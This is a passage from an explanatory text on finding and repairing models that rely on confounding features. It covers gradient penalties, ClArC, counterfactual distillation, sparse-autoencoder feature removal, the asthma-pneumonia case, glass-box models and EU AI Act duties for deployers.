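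The strongest argument for calling the model unfit is that its decisions may change in untested situations. The hiring models looked fair until the prompts included a company's description. Pooling results across many positions can also hide disparities in some of them. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues analysed 4 million real applications to 156 employers, all screened by one vendor's algorithms, which were not language models. Earlier research had pooled a vendor's data and found little disparity. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found that 25.87% of Black applicants' applications went to positions where the algorithm put Black applicants at a disadvantage by the standards of US employment law.

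Both cases show that a lender should test more outputs, in more realistic settings, but not that internal differences predict which models will fail. Karvonen and Marks looked for such a link and saw hints that models in which more race and gender features affected decisions later showed more bias. But they had only a few models and many ways to analyse them, and their attempts to predict which warnings would fail gave inconsistent results. Until someone establishes this link, a lender can use steering to help decide where to test, but not as a substitute for testing.

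Internal differences matter more if the lender plans to use the model's internal representations directly or retrain the model. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) describes models that represent an ambiguous picture of a florist or nurse as female but answer "male" when forced to choose. Companies often feed such representations into search or screening systems, which bypasses the training that made the answers acceptable. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) found that some models with little bias in their outputs still contained gender information internally, and that retraining only the final layer brought the bias back.

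Rejecting a model because some intervention could make it discriminate is too strict for a lender that uses the model unchanged. Almost any model that can read names would fail that test, so the standard would not identify the dangerous ones. A more useful test would measure how far activations spread along the race direction across the lender's own prompts and applicants, and steer only within that range. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) includes a check of this kind, in which the edited activations stayed within about 10% of their original size and pointed in almost the same direction. If edits that small changed mortgage decisions, the lender would have good reason to distrust the model, even with equal approval rates in all 1,500 pairs.

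## Repairing a model once the fault is known

Karvonen and Marks reduced the bias of hiring models by editing activations while the models ran, without retraining them. Most other repairs retrain all or part of the model, and the diagnosis determines what the developer changes. If the model relies on a tag that is always in one corner, cropping that corner from every image may be enough. But cropping cannot remove a colour cast or the size of a follicle, and if a tag lies over the lung, cropping it out would also remove part of the lung. In these cases, developers use a heat map, a concept direction, a counterfactual explanation or a list of internal features to weaken the model's reliance on the confounding feature.

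### Penalising reliance on a marked region

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. The usual loss is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty for relying on parts of the input that an expert has marked as irrelevant. Their loss is

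−Σₙ Σₖ *y*ₙₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (*A*ₙⱼ · ∂/∂*x*ₙⱼ Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

Here *n* runs over the training images, *j* over the pixels *x* and *k* over the possible answers. The label *y* is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, and *ŷ* is the probability the model gives each answer. The expert's mask *A* is 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 elsewhere. The derivative measures how much the log probabilities change when a pixel gets slightly brighter, so the middle term grows when the model responds to pixels marked as irrelevant. The last term keeps the model's parameters θ small, which makes its output change more smoothly. The two λs set the strength of these penalties.

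Ross and colleagues tested whether penalising a network for relying on a confounding feature would repair it. They used images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% right in training but only 55% in the test. The same network scored 96% in the test when trained on digits without squares. Penalising reliance on the squares brought test accuracy back to about 96%.

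Developers normally choose settings like λ₁ by accuracy on validation data, which are cases set aside for comparing versions of a model. This fails if the validation images contain the same misleading squares, because the version that relies on the squares will score highest. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the ordinary loss. Values ten times larger or smaller made little difference, but with a far larger λ₁ the model did no better than random guessing.

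The expert doesn't have to mark every image. In an artificial task, two rules separated the classes equally well, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. The network always learned the corner rule. It switched to the top-row rule when the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. Fifty marked images were enough when every training batch included some of them.

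A variant needs an expert only at the end. The developer trains a model, marks the pixels with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trains another model and repeats. This produces a series of models that rely on different evidence, and an expert picks the one that uses the best evidence. On the digits, the second model in the series was as accurate as a network trained without squares.

### Flat at the training images, steep in between

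The penalty constrains only how the output responds to small changes around the training images. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) object in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that a model can satisfy the penalty and still rely on the marked feature.

Suppose every training X-ray has either no hospital tag (*t* = 0) or a fully dark one (*t* = 1), and the model's probability of pneumonia is 0.2 + 0.6(3*t*² − 2*t*³). Adding the tag raises the probability from 20% to 80%. But the slope of this curve is zero at both ends, so making a tag slightly lighter or darker barely changes the probability, and a penalty on the slope is zero for every training X-ray.

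Heo and colleagues proved that, in a simple class of statistical models, the output can still change with the irrelevant feature even when the slope is zero at every training point. Only making the whole function very smooth limits this change, but smoothing also weakens the model's response to valid evidence. When they penalised gradients in a model that sorts diseased leaves from healthy ones, its heat maps shrank to a small part of each leaf.

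Their alternative alters the marked region during training and requires the right answer anyway. If *m* is the expert's mask, the loss for an image *x* becomes

loss(*x*) + α · max loss(*x* + ε*m*),

where the maximum is over all changes ε up to a chosen size. In practice an algorithm searches for the most damaging change, and it may miss the worst one when the marked region is large. Combining both penalties gave the best result on two of these three tasks. The table shows accuracy in the worst group.

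| Task | Confounding feature | No repair | Gradient penalty | Damaging changes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | A decoy filling half the image | 10.5% | 46.2% | 51.4% | 95.8% |
| Diseased leaves | The background | 54.8% | 68.2% | 78.5% | 76.7% |
| Skin cancer | A coloured patch beside the lesion | 55.9% | 60.2% | 64.4% | 67.5% |

The repair would make the model miss many more cancers, a serious drawback that the skin-cancer figures obscure. About half of the harmless lesions had a patch next to them, so the unrepaired model tended to mistake harmless lesions without a patch for cancer. The gradient penalty raised the model's accuracy on those lesions from 55.9% to 67.1% but lowered its accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%, so it would miss about 37 cancers in 100 instead of 20.

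The average of those two accuracies fell slightly, from 67.8% to 65.2%. The penalty therefore seems to have made the model diagnose cancer less often, without making it any better at telling cancers from unpatched harmless lesions. Raising the cut-off for calling a lesion cancer would probably have had much the same effect. Heo and colleagues' combined method did a little better, averaging 70.0%, but it still missed about 30 cancers in 100.

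### Removing a concept direction

An expert can't draw a mask around a colour cast, so a family of methods called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) works on a concept direction instead. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) introduced these methods and tested them on everyday photographs, faces and skin lesions.

The developer needs some images with the confounding feature and some without it, all from one class. A reliable way to find the direction is to subtract the average activations of the images without the feature from the average of those with it. Let *v* be that difference, rescaled to length 1, and let *z* be the average activations of the images without the feature. The repair inserts a step after the chosen layer that replaces any activations *a* with

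*a*′ = *a* − (*a*·*v* − *z*·*v*)*v*.

This projection works like the midpoint edit for race and sex, but it moves every image to the average of the untagged ones. Suppose tagged X-rays average 9 along the tag direction and untagged ones average 3, and each unit adds 0.5 to the log odds of pneumonia. The tag then adds 3 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by about 20. After the projection, every X-ray has a value of 3 along that direction, so the tag adds nothing to the log odds.

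Afterwards, the developer can retrain the later layers but must keep the earlier ones fixed. If the earlier layers were retrained, the network might learn to represent the tag along another direction, which the projection wouldn't remove.

The projection changes every image, including those that never had the tag. If signs of disease lie partly along *v*, it removes some of them too. Choosing the layer is also difficult. When Delzer and Bender applied the projection to models that recognise blond hair, the best layer was the fourth in one version of the task and the sixth in another.

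A newer version, RR-ClArC, leaves the activations alone and adds a penalty to the loss,

λ(∇ₐ *f*(*a*) · *v*)²,

where *f* is the model's output and the gradient measures how the output responds to the activations. This is the idea of Ross and colleagues applied to a concept rather than to pixels, and it allows a developer to correct some classes and leave others alone. The objection of Heo and colleagues should apply here too, since the penalty again flattens the output only around the training images.

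### Adding counterfactual examples

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) changes the training data. A generator makes counterfactual explanations for every training image, like the one that made a watermark bolder when it should have produced a smile. An expert then judges whether the true class has changed along with the model's decision.

If the person in the new picture is smiling, the change was valid, and in Delzer and Bender's version the developer discards the picture. If only the watermark has changed, the picture goes into the training set with its original label, "not smiling". The training set then contains many unsmiling faces with bold watermarks, which were rare in the original data, so the model has to learn another feature to tell the classes apart.

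With CFKD, the expert only has to recognize a smile, and nobody has to suspect the watermark beforehand. CFKD also works when the confounding feature matches the label in every training image. Last-layer retraining doesn't work in that case, because it has to balance groups of images and some of those groups are empty.

CFKD's results depend heavily on the image generator. Bender and colleagues tried four generators on tissue images that a model had learned to sort by colour cast. Their own generator raised average group accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%. Of the other three, one made no difference and two lowered it, to 50.8% and 48.4%. On a simpler task, an "expert" that answered at random reduced the model's accuracy to chance, so the gains came from the expert's answers, not just from the extra pictures.

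Bender and colleagues decide when to stop repairing a model by measuring feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals that the expert accepts as valid. This share should rise as the model comes to rely on the right feature, and measuring it requires no labels for the confounding feature.

### Removing internal features

A developer can repair a language model by using a sparse autoencoder to find the features behind a decision and then removing the ones that shouldn't matter. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) calls this method SHIFT and tests it on a classifier that labels people as professors or nurses based on short biographies.

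The classifier was a simple one built on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it could succeed by using gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

SHIFT first estimates how much the classifier's loss changes when each feature is set to zero. Computing this separately for every feature would take too long, so the method approximates it with gradients. This produced a list of 67 influential features.

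The researchers then looked at the texts that activated each feature most strongly and the words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to the person's profession, including one that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women, and set them to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the original data without those features.

In the table, "matches gender" is how often the classifier labeled a woman a nurse or a man a professor. A classifier that did not use gender would score about 50%.

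| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT almost matched a classifier trained on balanced data, although it used no labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors. Using balanced data instead of human judgement to pick the 55 features that contributed most to gender gave the same profession accuracy but a lower worst-group accuracy, at 62.9%. The researchers couldn't apply the method to individual neurons, because almost none had a recognisable meaning.

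Marks and colleagues built the gender confound themselves, so they knew what to look for, although the method doesn't require that knowledge. A reviewer who didn't suspect a gender confound might not have rejected the same 55 features.

Later papers have automated SHIFT and improved on it slightly. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) lets a language model, or a classifier trained to detect gender, choose the features. It measures the repair by

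(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before).

By this formula, Marks and colleagues' repair without retraining recovered (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 86%, of the possible gain. *SAEBench* (2025) adopted the score as a standard test of sparse autoencoders. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports a further gain of 1.7% in profession accuracy from autoencoders trained on specialised text, but it used balanced labels to choose the features. The method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) matches or, in some cases, slightly exceeds SHIFT's accuracy on profession, and its predictions agree with gender about 50% of the time.

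There are two reasons to be cautious about these scores. First, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found that the standard score depends on how the researcher trains the classifier, such as how many examples it processes at a time. Second, these papers largely test on the same collection of biographies, and real confounding features may be much harder to separate from valid evidence. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) had to give a quarter of the training biographies the wrong profession, because words about the job otherwise predicted the profession too well for gender to be a competitive clue. When Ahsan and Wallace removed the features related to race from models reading hospital notes, the racial gap in realistic tasks hardly changed.

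### Repairs that need group labels but no explanation

A developer who already knows which images have the confounding feature doesn't need an interpretation tool. The developer can sort the images into groups, such as sick patients without the tag, and change how much the rare groups count in training. Amsterdam similarly reweighted its welfare cases by nationality.

Last-layer retraining assumes that the network has learned to detect both the tag and the disease, and that its final layer merely gives the tag too much weight. The developer retrains only that layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from every group. This takes minutes, but the smallest group limits the size of the set. With eight sick patients without the tag, the balanced set can have only 32 images, eight from each of the four groups.

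Another method, Group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. Suppose common groups make up 98% of the data with a loss of 0.1, and a rare group makes up 2% with a loss of 3.0. The average is 0.158. A change that raises the common loss to 0.2 and lowers the rare one to 1.0 would be an improvement under Group DRO, because the worst loss falls from 3.0 to 1.0, but ordinary training would avoid it because the average rises to 0.216. However, a large network can memorise a handful of rare images, which lowers their training loss without improving predictions for new patients. Developers counter this by stopping training early and keeping the model's weights small.

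Both methods still need group labels from a diagnosis. If the labels come from Spectral Relevance Analysis, its mistakes carry over into the repair.

### Comparing the repairs

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a comparison of five repairs on the same faulty image models. Their nine settings covered the tasks on which they also tested Spectral Relevance Analysis. Except for the follicles, each setting had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with eight training images in each rare group. The table gives average group accuracy on new images for six of the settings and the mean over all nine. The group-based and ClArC repairs received the true group labels.

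| Setting | No repair | Last layer | Group DRO | ClArC projection | ClArC penalty | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling, one rare group | 59.4% | 58.2% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| Blond hair, one rare group | 76.2% | 76.9% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |
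| Tissue, two rare groups | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Tissue, one rare group | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Mean of all nine settings | 64.7% | 68.8% | 71.3% | 75.2% | 78.9% | 84.1% |

The three repair methods that use explanations beat the other two on average. CFKD came first in six settings, and its best result was on the artificial squares, where it raised accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5%.

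The advantage nearly disappears on the medical images. Averaged over the two tissue settings and the follicles, the five repairs score between 75.9% and 79.3%, compared with 67.7% without repair. With so few settings, a hospital could not confidently choose among the repairs. It would also be unlikely to use any of the repaired models as they stand, since none got more than 76% right in its worst group.

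In the tissue setting with one rare group, CFKD left average accuracy at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 75.6% in the same setting. Delzer and Bender couldn't explain the failure. The generated images looked plausible to them, and in some only the colour cast had changed, as CFKD requires. But they aren't pathologists, and no reference shows what a correct counterfactual of a tissue sample should look like.

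Several features of the study favoured CFKD. Bender helped devise the method, and both authors worked on the 2025 paper about it. The generated images were judged by a second model instead of a human expert, and that model had learned the task from balanced data that the other repairs never received. A pathologist tired from judging thousands of images might provide less help. Bender and colleagues found that CFKD also improves models whose training data have no planted confound, and they suggest that it removes other, unknown ones. The improvement could also occur because the second model is better at the task and the repaired model learns from it.

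Last-layer retraining was tested under unusually hard conditions. Its developers recommend using fresh images, but here it received 32 images from the original training set. In most settings the faulty model already classified all of them correctly, so there was almost nothing left to learn from them. On the follicles, with 372 images and some mistakes to correct, it came second. Its results also vary between studies. For the tissue images with two rare groups, both studies start from 55.3%, but Bender and colleagues report 71.9% after last-layer retraining, while the later comparison reports 63.2%.

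Except in the follicle data, the validation set held only two images from each rare group, and the researchers used it to choose among many versions of each ClArC repair. A model that guesses on a rare group has a one-in-four chance of getting both images right, so among 20 such models guessing independently, at least one almost certainly will. The versions that looked best on the validation set were therefore sometimes poor on new images, and the ClArC methods might do better with more data. CFKD largely avoided this problem because it chose by feedback accuracy instead.

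True group labels helped CFKD's competitors. When the labels came from Spectral Relevance Analysis instead, the ClArC penalty scored 68.8% on the follicles, below the unrepaired model's 72.5%.

All of these models were small networks trained from scratch. Bender and colleagues also tried CFKD on UNI, a foundation model for pathology, with much smaller gains. CFKD raised accuracy on tissue from 70.6% to 75.2% when they trained only a final layer on top of UNI, and from 67.9% to 70.6% when they retrained the whole model. Last-layer retraining reached 73.6% and 68.3% in the same two settings. A hospital that adapts a large existing model should expect gains closer to these than to the jump from 51.1% to 94.5%.

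### Checking that a repair worked

After the repair, the developer should first repeat the intervention test that exposed the fault. If pasting a hospital tag onto eligible X-rays changed the predicted class of 88% of them before the repair, it should now change hardly more than pasting a neutral patch does. The test should also vary the tag's wording, size and position, because a model may learn to ignore one tag and still respond to a slightly different one.

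The developer should test the repair by editing the picture and checking whether the diagnosis changes, not by reusing the measure that the repair optimised. After a gradient penalty, gradient heat maps will show low values over the marked region whether or not the model still relies on it, as the example of the dark tag shows. A ClArC projection always brings the activations to the same point along the chosen direction, so measuring them along that direction cannot show whether the repair worked.

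A model can pass this test and still perform poorly, as one that calls every X-ray healthy would, since it doesn't rely on the tag at all. The developer therefore also needs each group's accuracy on new data that wasn't used to repair the model or choose the repair's settings. An average across groups can hide a decline in the worst one. On one version of the blond-hair task, last-layer retraining raised average group accuracy from 72.7% to 73.1%, while worst-group accuracy fell from 38.2% to 35.8%.

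Rare groups need enough test cases for their accuracy to be measured reliably. With 100 sick patients without the tag, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. With 20 patients, the margin is about 18 points, too wide to show whether most repairs helped. Finding 100 such patients may take a hospital longer than the repair itself. Their X-rays could also have been used for training instead, where they would probably have prevented some of the fault.

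The two tests are most informative together. Suppose pasting the tag no longer changes any diagnosis, but accuracy for sick patients without the tag is as low as before. The model may never have learned to read lungs well, or it may now rely on another feature that goes with the tag, such as the contrast of the scanner in the same ward.

A model that is stopped from using one feature can easily switch to another. In Ross and colleagues' artificial task, penalising the network for using the corners made it switch completely to the top row. Both rules were valid there, but a penalty works the same way when the second rule relies on another confounding feature. Some of the later models in their digit series began to use the grey squares again. Delzer and Bender's tissue images had a colour cast, but also a black bar that appeared only on healthy tissue and that a model could easily use instead.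 A developer who removed the colour cast and tested only for colour would not notice if the model had switched to the bar.

To find out whether the repaired model relies on a new feature, the developer has to search it as if nothing were known about it. Counterfactual explanations help because they don't require anyone to name the feature in advance. Bender and colleagues compared them before and after CFKD. To flip the model's decision, the generator changed a follicle's size before the repair and the cells inside it afterwards. On the blond-hair task, it changed make-up before the repair and hair colour afterwards. These are only a few selected pictures, and a developer would want to count how often each kind of change occurs across a random sample.

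The developer can also test the repaired model on X-rays from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training data, where the tag, the scanner and the mix of patients may all differ. If worst-group accuracy has risen at the first hospital but not at the new one, the developer should suspect that the model now relies on a different clue specific to the first hospital, and diagnose the fault again.

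## Choosing between repair, restricted use and rejection

Retraining can repair a model only if the training data contain the evidence it should have used. When they don't, the deployer has to correct the model by hand, limit its use or reject it. In the best-known example, several models learned that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk ones at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features. On another, the network led by only about 0.02.

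The team also tried a system that learned readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

Using the rule to decide admissions could have killed people. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. The records contain almost no asthmatic patients treated at home, so a model learns a 5% risk. That is well below the overall death rate of about 11%, so the model recommends home treatment, and 20 out of 100 asthmatic patients die instead of 5. The model correctly estimates the risk for asthmatic patients who get intensive care, but the hospital needs the risk for those treated at home. A held-out test would not expose the mistake, because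 the asthmatic patients in the test set went to intensive care too.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as training without asthmatic patients, but rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

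This caution reduced accuracy. On the first dataset, logistic regression ranked a patient who died as lower risk than one who survived 23% of the time, compared with 14% for the network. Some patients whom the network would have admitted might therefore have gone home. Caruana and colleagues don't estimate how many, so it is unclear whether the choice saved lives overall.

### Editing a glass-box model

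Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset with a glass-box model. It adds up a curve for each of 46 features and a small grid of values for each of ten pairs of features:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

They also trained models to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUC of each model.

| Model | Readable? | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
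|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Curves only | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Curves and pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The readable model with pairwise terms came first on pneumonia and practically tied for first on readmission. The comparison didn't include a neural network, but the readable model beat logistic regression by 0.014 on the pneumonia data, which is close to the neural network's lead in the 1990s.

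The glass-box model also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. A doctor can correct this by setting the asthma term to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Suppose a patient's other features give log odds of −2.2, which is a risk of about 10%, and asthma contributes −0.5. The predicted risk is then about 6%. Setting the term to zero raises it to 10%, and redrawing it at +0.5 raises it to about 15%.

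The data, including the test set, can't show whether +0.5 is right. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, says that collecting the correct data would be unethical because it would mean withholding treatment from asthmatic patients. The new value therefore has to come from medical judgement. The edited model will probably score slightly lower on the test set, because it no longer predicts how well intensive care works.

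Setting the term to zero is safer than deleting asthma from the data and retraining. Caruana and colleagues warn that retraining without a feature changes the curves of correlated features. The curve for wheezing, for example, could absorb part of the asthma pattern.

In the curves, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, probably for the same reason as asthma. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says he believes the 1990s network had learned such patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew at the time, because the rule-based system had produced no rules about them. Repairing only the asthma problem would have put other patients at risk, so the decision to reject the network looks better in hindsight. But logistic regression was also readable, and it presumably had a weight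 for chest pain that someone could have questioned 20 years earlier.

An insurer would want the unedited model. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls it correct for actuarial use, where the aim is to predict deaths under the care patients actually receive. Whether the same curve is a fault or useful information therefore depends on what the deployer uses the model for.

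### What decides the verdict

The right choice between repair, restricted use and rejection depends on whether the data contain valid evidence for the task, whether the deployer can verify a repair, who suffers from the remaining errors, and what would replace the model.

If the developer blanks out the hospital tags on the X-rays and retrains the model, it can still learn from the lungs. The pneumonia records held almost no information about asthmatic patients treated at home, so no retraining method could have taught the model their risk. The hospital could instead have edited the model by hand, or restricted its use by sending every asthmatic patient to a doctor. That rule is easy to follow because the hospital usually knows who has asthma.

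A restriction works only if staff can tell which cases it allows before they use the model. The model that relied on the tag was accurate when the tag agreed with the diagnosis, but a hospital can't limit the model to those patients without already knowing their diagnoses.

The deployer also has to be able to check a repair. If the hospital has X-rays from only five sick patients without the tag, it can't tell whether the repair worked. It should then treat the model as still faulty, which probably means rejecting it or having a doctor read each X-ray before seeing the model's answer.

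The comparison with current practice can be surprisingly favourable to a faulty model. Suppose the hospital's doctors are right 85% of the time, with or without a tag. By the formula 0.49 + 0.5*p*, the faulty model beats them only when the tag agrees with the diagnosis in more than 72% of cases, as it does at the first hospital but not at the second. Suppose also that a repaired model would be right 88% of the time for everyone. These are the mistakes each would make for 1,000 patients at the first hospital:

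| Patients | Doctors | Faulty model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 whose tag agrees with the diagnosis | 135 | 9 | 108 |
| 100 whose tag disagrees | 15 | 51 | 12 |
| Total | 150 | 60 | 120 |

The faulty model makes by far the fewest mistakes, which is a serious point in its favor. But 51 of its 60 mistakes fall on 100 patients, who would have been much better off with a doctor. Its advantage also depends on which wards print tags. The repaired model is more accurate wherever the tag agrees in less than 78% of cases, and it does better than the doctors for both groups. It is the better choice for any hospital that can't guarantee its tagging habits, even though its test score is six points lower.

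Comparing a model with current practice requires figures for that practice. Amsterdam had such figures before its Smart Check pilot, but Lighthouse Reports points out that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. A deployer can avoid this by sending a random sample of cases through the old process throughout the trial.

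### Why a clean explanation cannot approve a model

A hospital could justify rejecting the tag model as follows:

1. A heat map suggests that the model relies on the tag.
2. Covering the tag changes many diagnoses.
3. A printed tag is not a valid basis for a diagnosis.
4. The hospital has no repair or restriction that it can verify, and its doctors do better than the model for the patients at risk.

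The heat map may be misleading, but this hardly matters once the hospital has covered the tag and counted how many predictions change. The third premise is a medical judgement, which is easy to make in this case. The fourth premise takes the most work to establish, and without it the argument supports only looking for a repair.

An argument for approval based on a clean explanation would need different premises:

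1. The explanation shows the model using only valid features.
2. If the model had a fault, the explanation would have shown it.
3. The reviewers would have recognised the fault.
4. A model without such a fault is fit for use.

The second premise is often false. Heat maps missed the blurred backgrounds in the hand X-rays, and the readable rules from the 1990s missed chest pain. The third premise was false for the clinicians who saw highlighted bone and still followed a model biased by age. The fourth was false for Smart Check, because anyone could read its 15 features and its errors still affected some groups more than others.

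Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of candidate models have a serious fault, and that an interpretation tool raises an alarm for 60% of the faulty models and 20% of the sound ones. A clean result should then lower a deployer's estimate of the probability of a fault from 30% to about 18%, and an alarm should raise it to 56%. An alarm also identifies a feature to test. If an intervention test confirms 95% of real faults and only 2% of false alarms, a positive result raises the estimate to 98%. A clean result gives the deployer no feature to test, so the estimate stays at about 18%.

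A clean result could still help a hospital decide which of two vendors' models to examine first. An intervention test can also support a narrow approval. If covering the tag changes none of 1,000 diagnoses, the hospital can be 95% confident that the tag decides fewer than about three in 1,000 similar cases, but the model could still rely on the scanner.

Rejecting a sound model also harms patients if the alternative is an overworked clinic that is right 70% of the time. The evidence can prove that a model has a fault, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the model is sound. A deployer that finds no fault therefore still has to decide under uncertainty, mostly from the model's measured errors in each group.

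### Rudin's case for glass-box models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that deployers should avoid this problem by not using opaque models for high-stakes decisions.

Her first premise is that an explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong. If a simple explanation matched the model in every case, the deployer could use the explanation and discard the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it misdescribes one decision in ten, and the people affected don't know whether theirs is one of them. Her second premise is that opaque models are often no more accurate when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared features. One of her examples is a short list of rules that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, using only age, sex and past offences.

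Rudin concludes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision when a readable one performs as well. Her milder proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate a readable one is.

Caruana and colleagues' results support her second premise for hospital records. The premise is much weaker for X-rays and free text, where a model has to build its own features from pixels or words. Rudin and others have developed image models that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, but a viewer still has to guess what the model counts as similar.

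Her first premise is persuasive for explanations that justify a decision to the person affected. It matters less when a deployer is looking for faults, because an unreliable explanation can still point to the right feature, and an intervention test can confirm that the model relies on it. Researchers used this approach to show that a horse classifier relied on a copyright tag.

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defended opaque models the same year in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it works, because experience and trials showed that it worked. London argues that medicine should likewise judge models by how well they perform in careful tests. This is a good reply if the test measures what happens when doctors act on the model. The pneumonia network would have passed a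 test on old records, and a trial might have revealed the asthma problem only after patients had died. Unlike a drug, a model that relies on a local tag also works differently from one hospital to the next.

The size of some interpretable models is another difficulty for Rudin's argument. The glass-box model for hospital readmission had more than 4,000 terms. For each of three patients, Caruana and colleagues showed the six terms that added most to the patient's risk, rather than trying to examine all the terms. Nobody is likely to read all of such a model, even though every part is readable, so a bad curve could easily go unnoticed.

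Even Rudin's short rule list raises a question of fairness, because it treats young men differently from young women. The reader can see this immediately, which is an advantage, but someone still has to decide whether a court should use the list.

These objections don't refute her milder proposal. For data in tables, a glass-box model takes little effort to train, and a deployer that knows the gap in accuracy can decide whether the extra accuracy is worth losing the ability to read and edit the model. Few people would question the choice of logistic regression if the gap had been 0.02 on both pneumonia datasets, but a gap of 0.09 made the decision much harder.

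### What the law requires of deployers

The European Union's AI Act gives deployers of "high-risk" systems some duties that match these verdicts. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and welfare decisions. The Act also covers AI in products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, that already need safety approval.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the main duties of deployers. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must monitor the system and, where they control its input data, make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must inform the provider and the authorities, and suspend its use. A hospital that covers the tag and sees many diagnoses change would seem to have such a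 reason.

The Act also requires that the people who oversee a system be able to do so in practice. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), they should be able to interpret its outputs, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. The clinicians followed the biased diagnostic model, which suggests that showing staff a heat map won't be enough to enable such oversight.

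The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of these duties:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 26, for the uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26, for the products in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86, the right to an explanation | 2 August 2026, at least formally |

Article 86 lets people ask a deployer to explain a decision that significantly harms them, if the deployer based it on a high-risk system from Annex III. The deployer must give them "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision (RGPD, *Article 86*). The 2026 regulation didn't postpone this article, so it applies from the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). But the rules that classify uses as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the right probably has little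 practical effect before then.

The EU AI Act exempts systems already in use when its high-risk rules begin unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption could discourage repairs because, if retraining counts as a significant change, fixing an old model would bring it under the rules.

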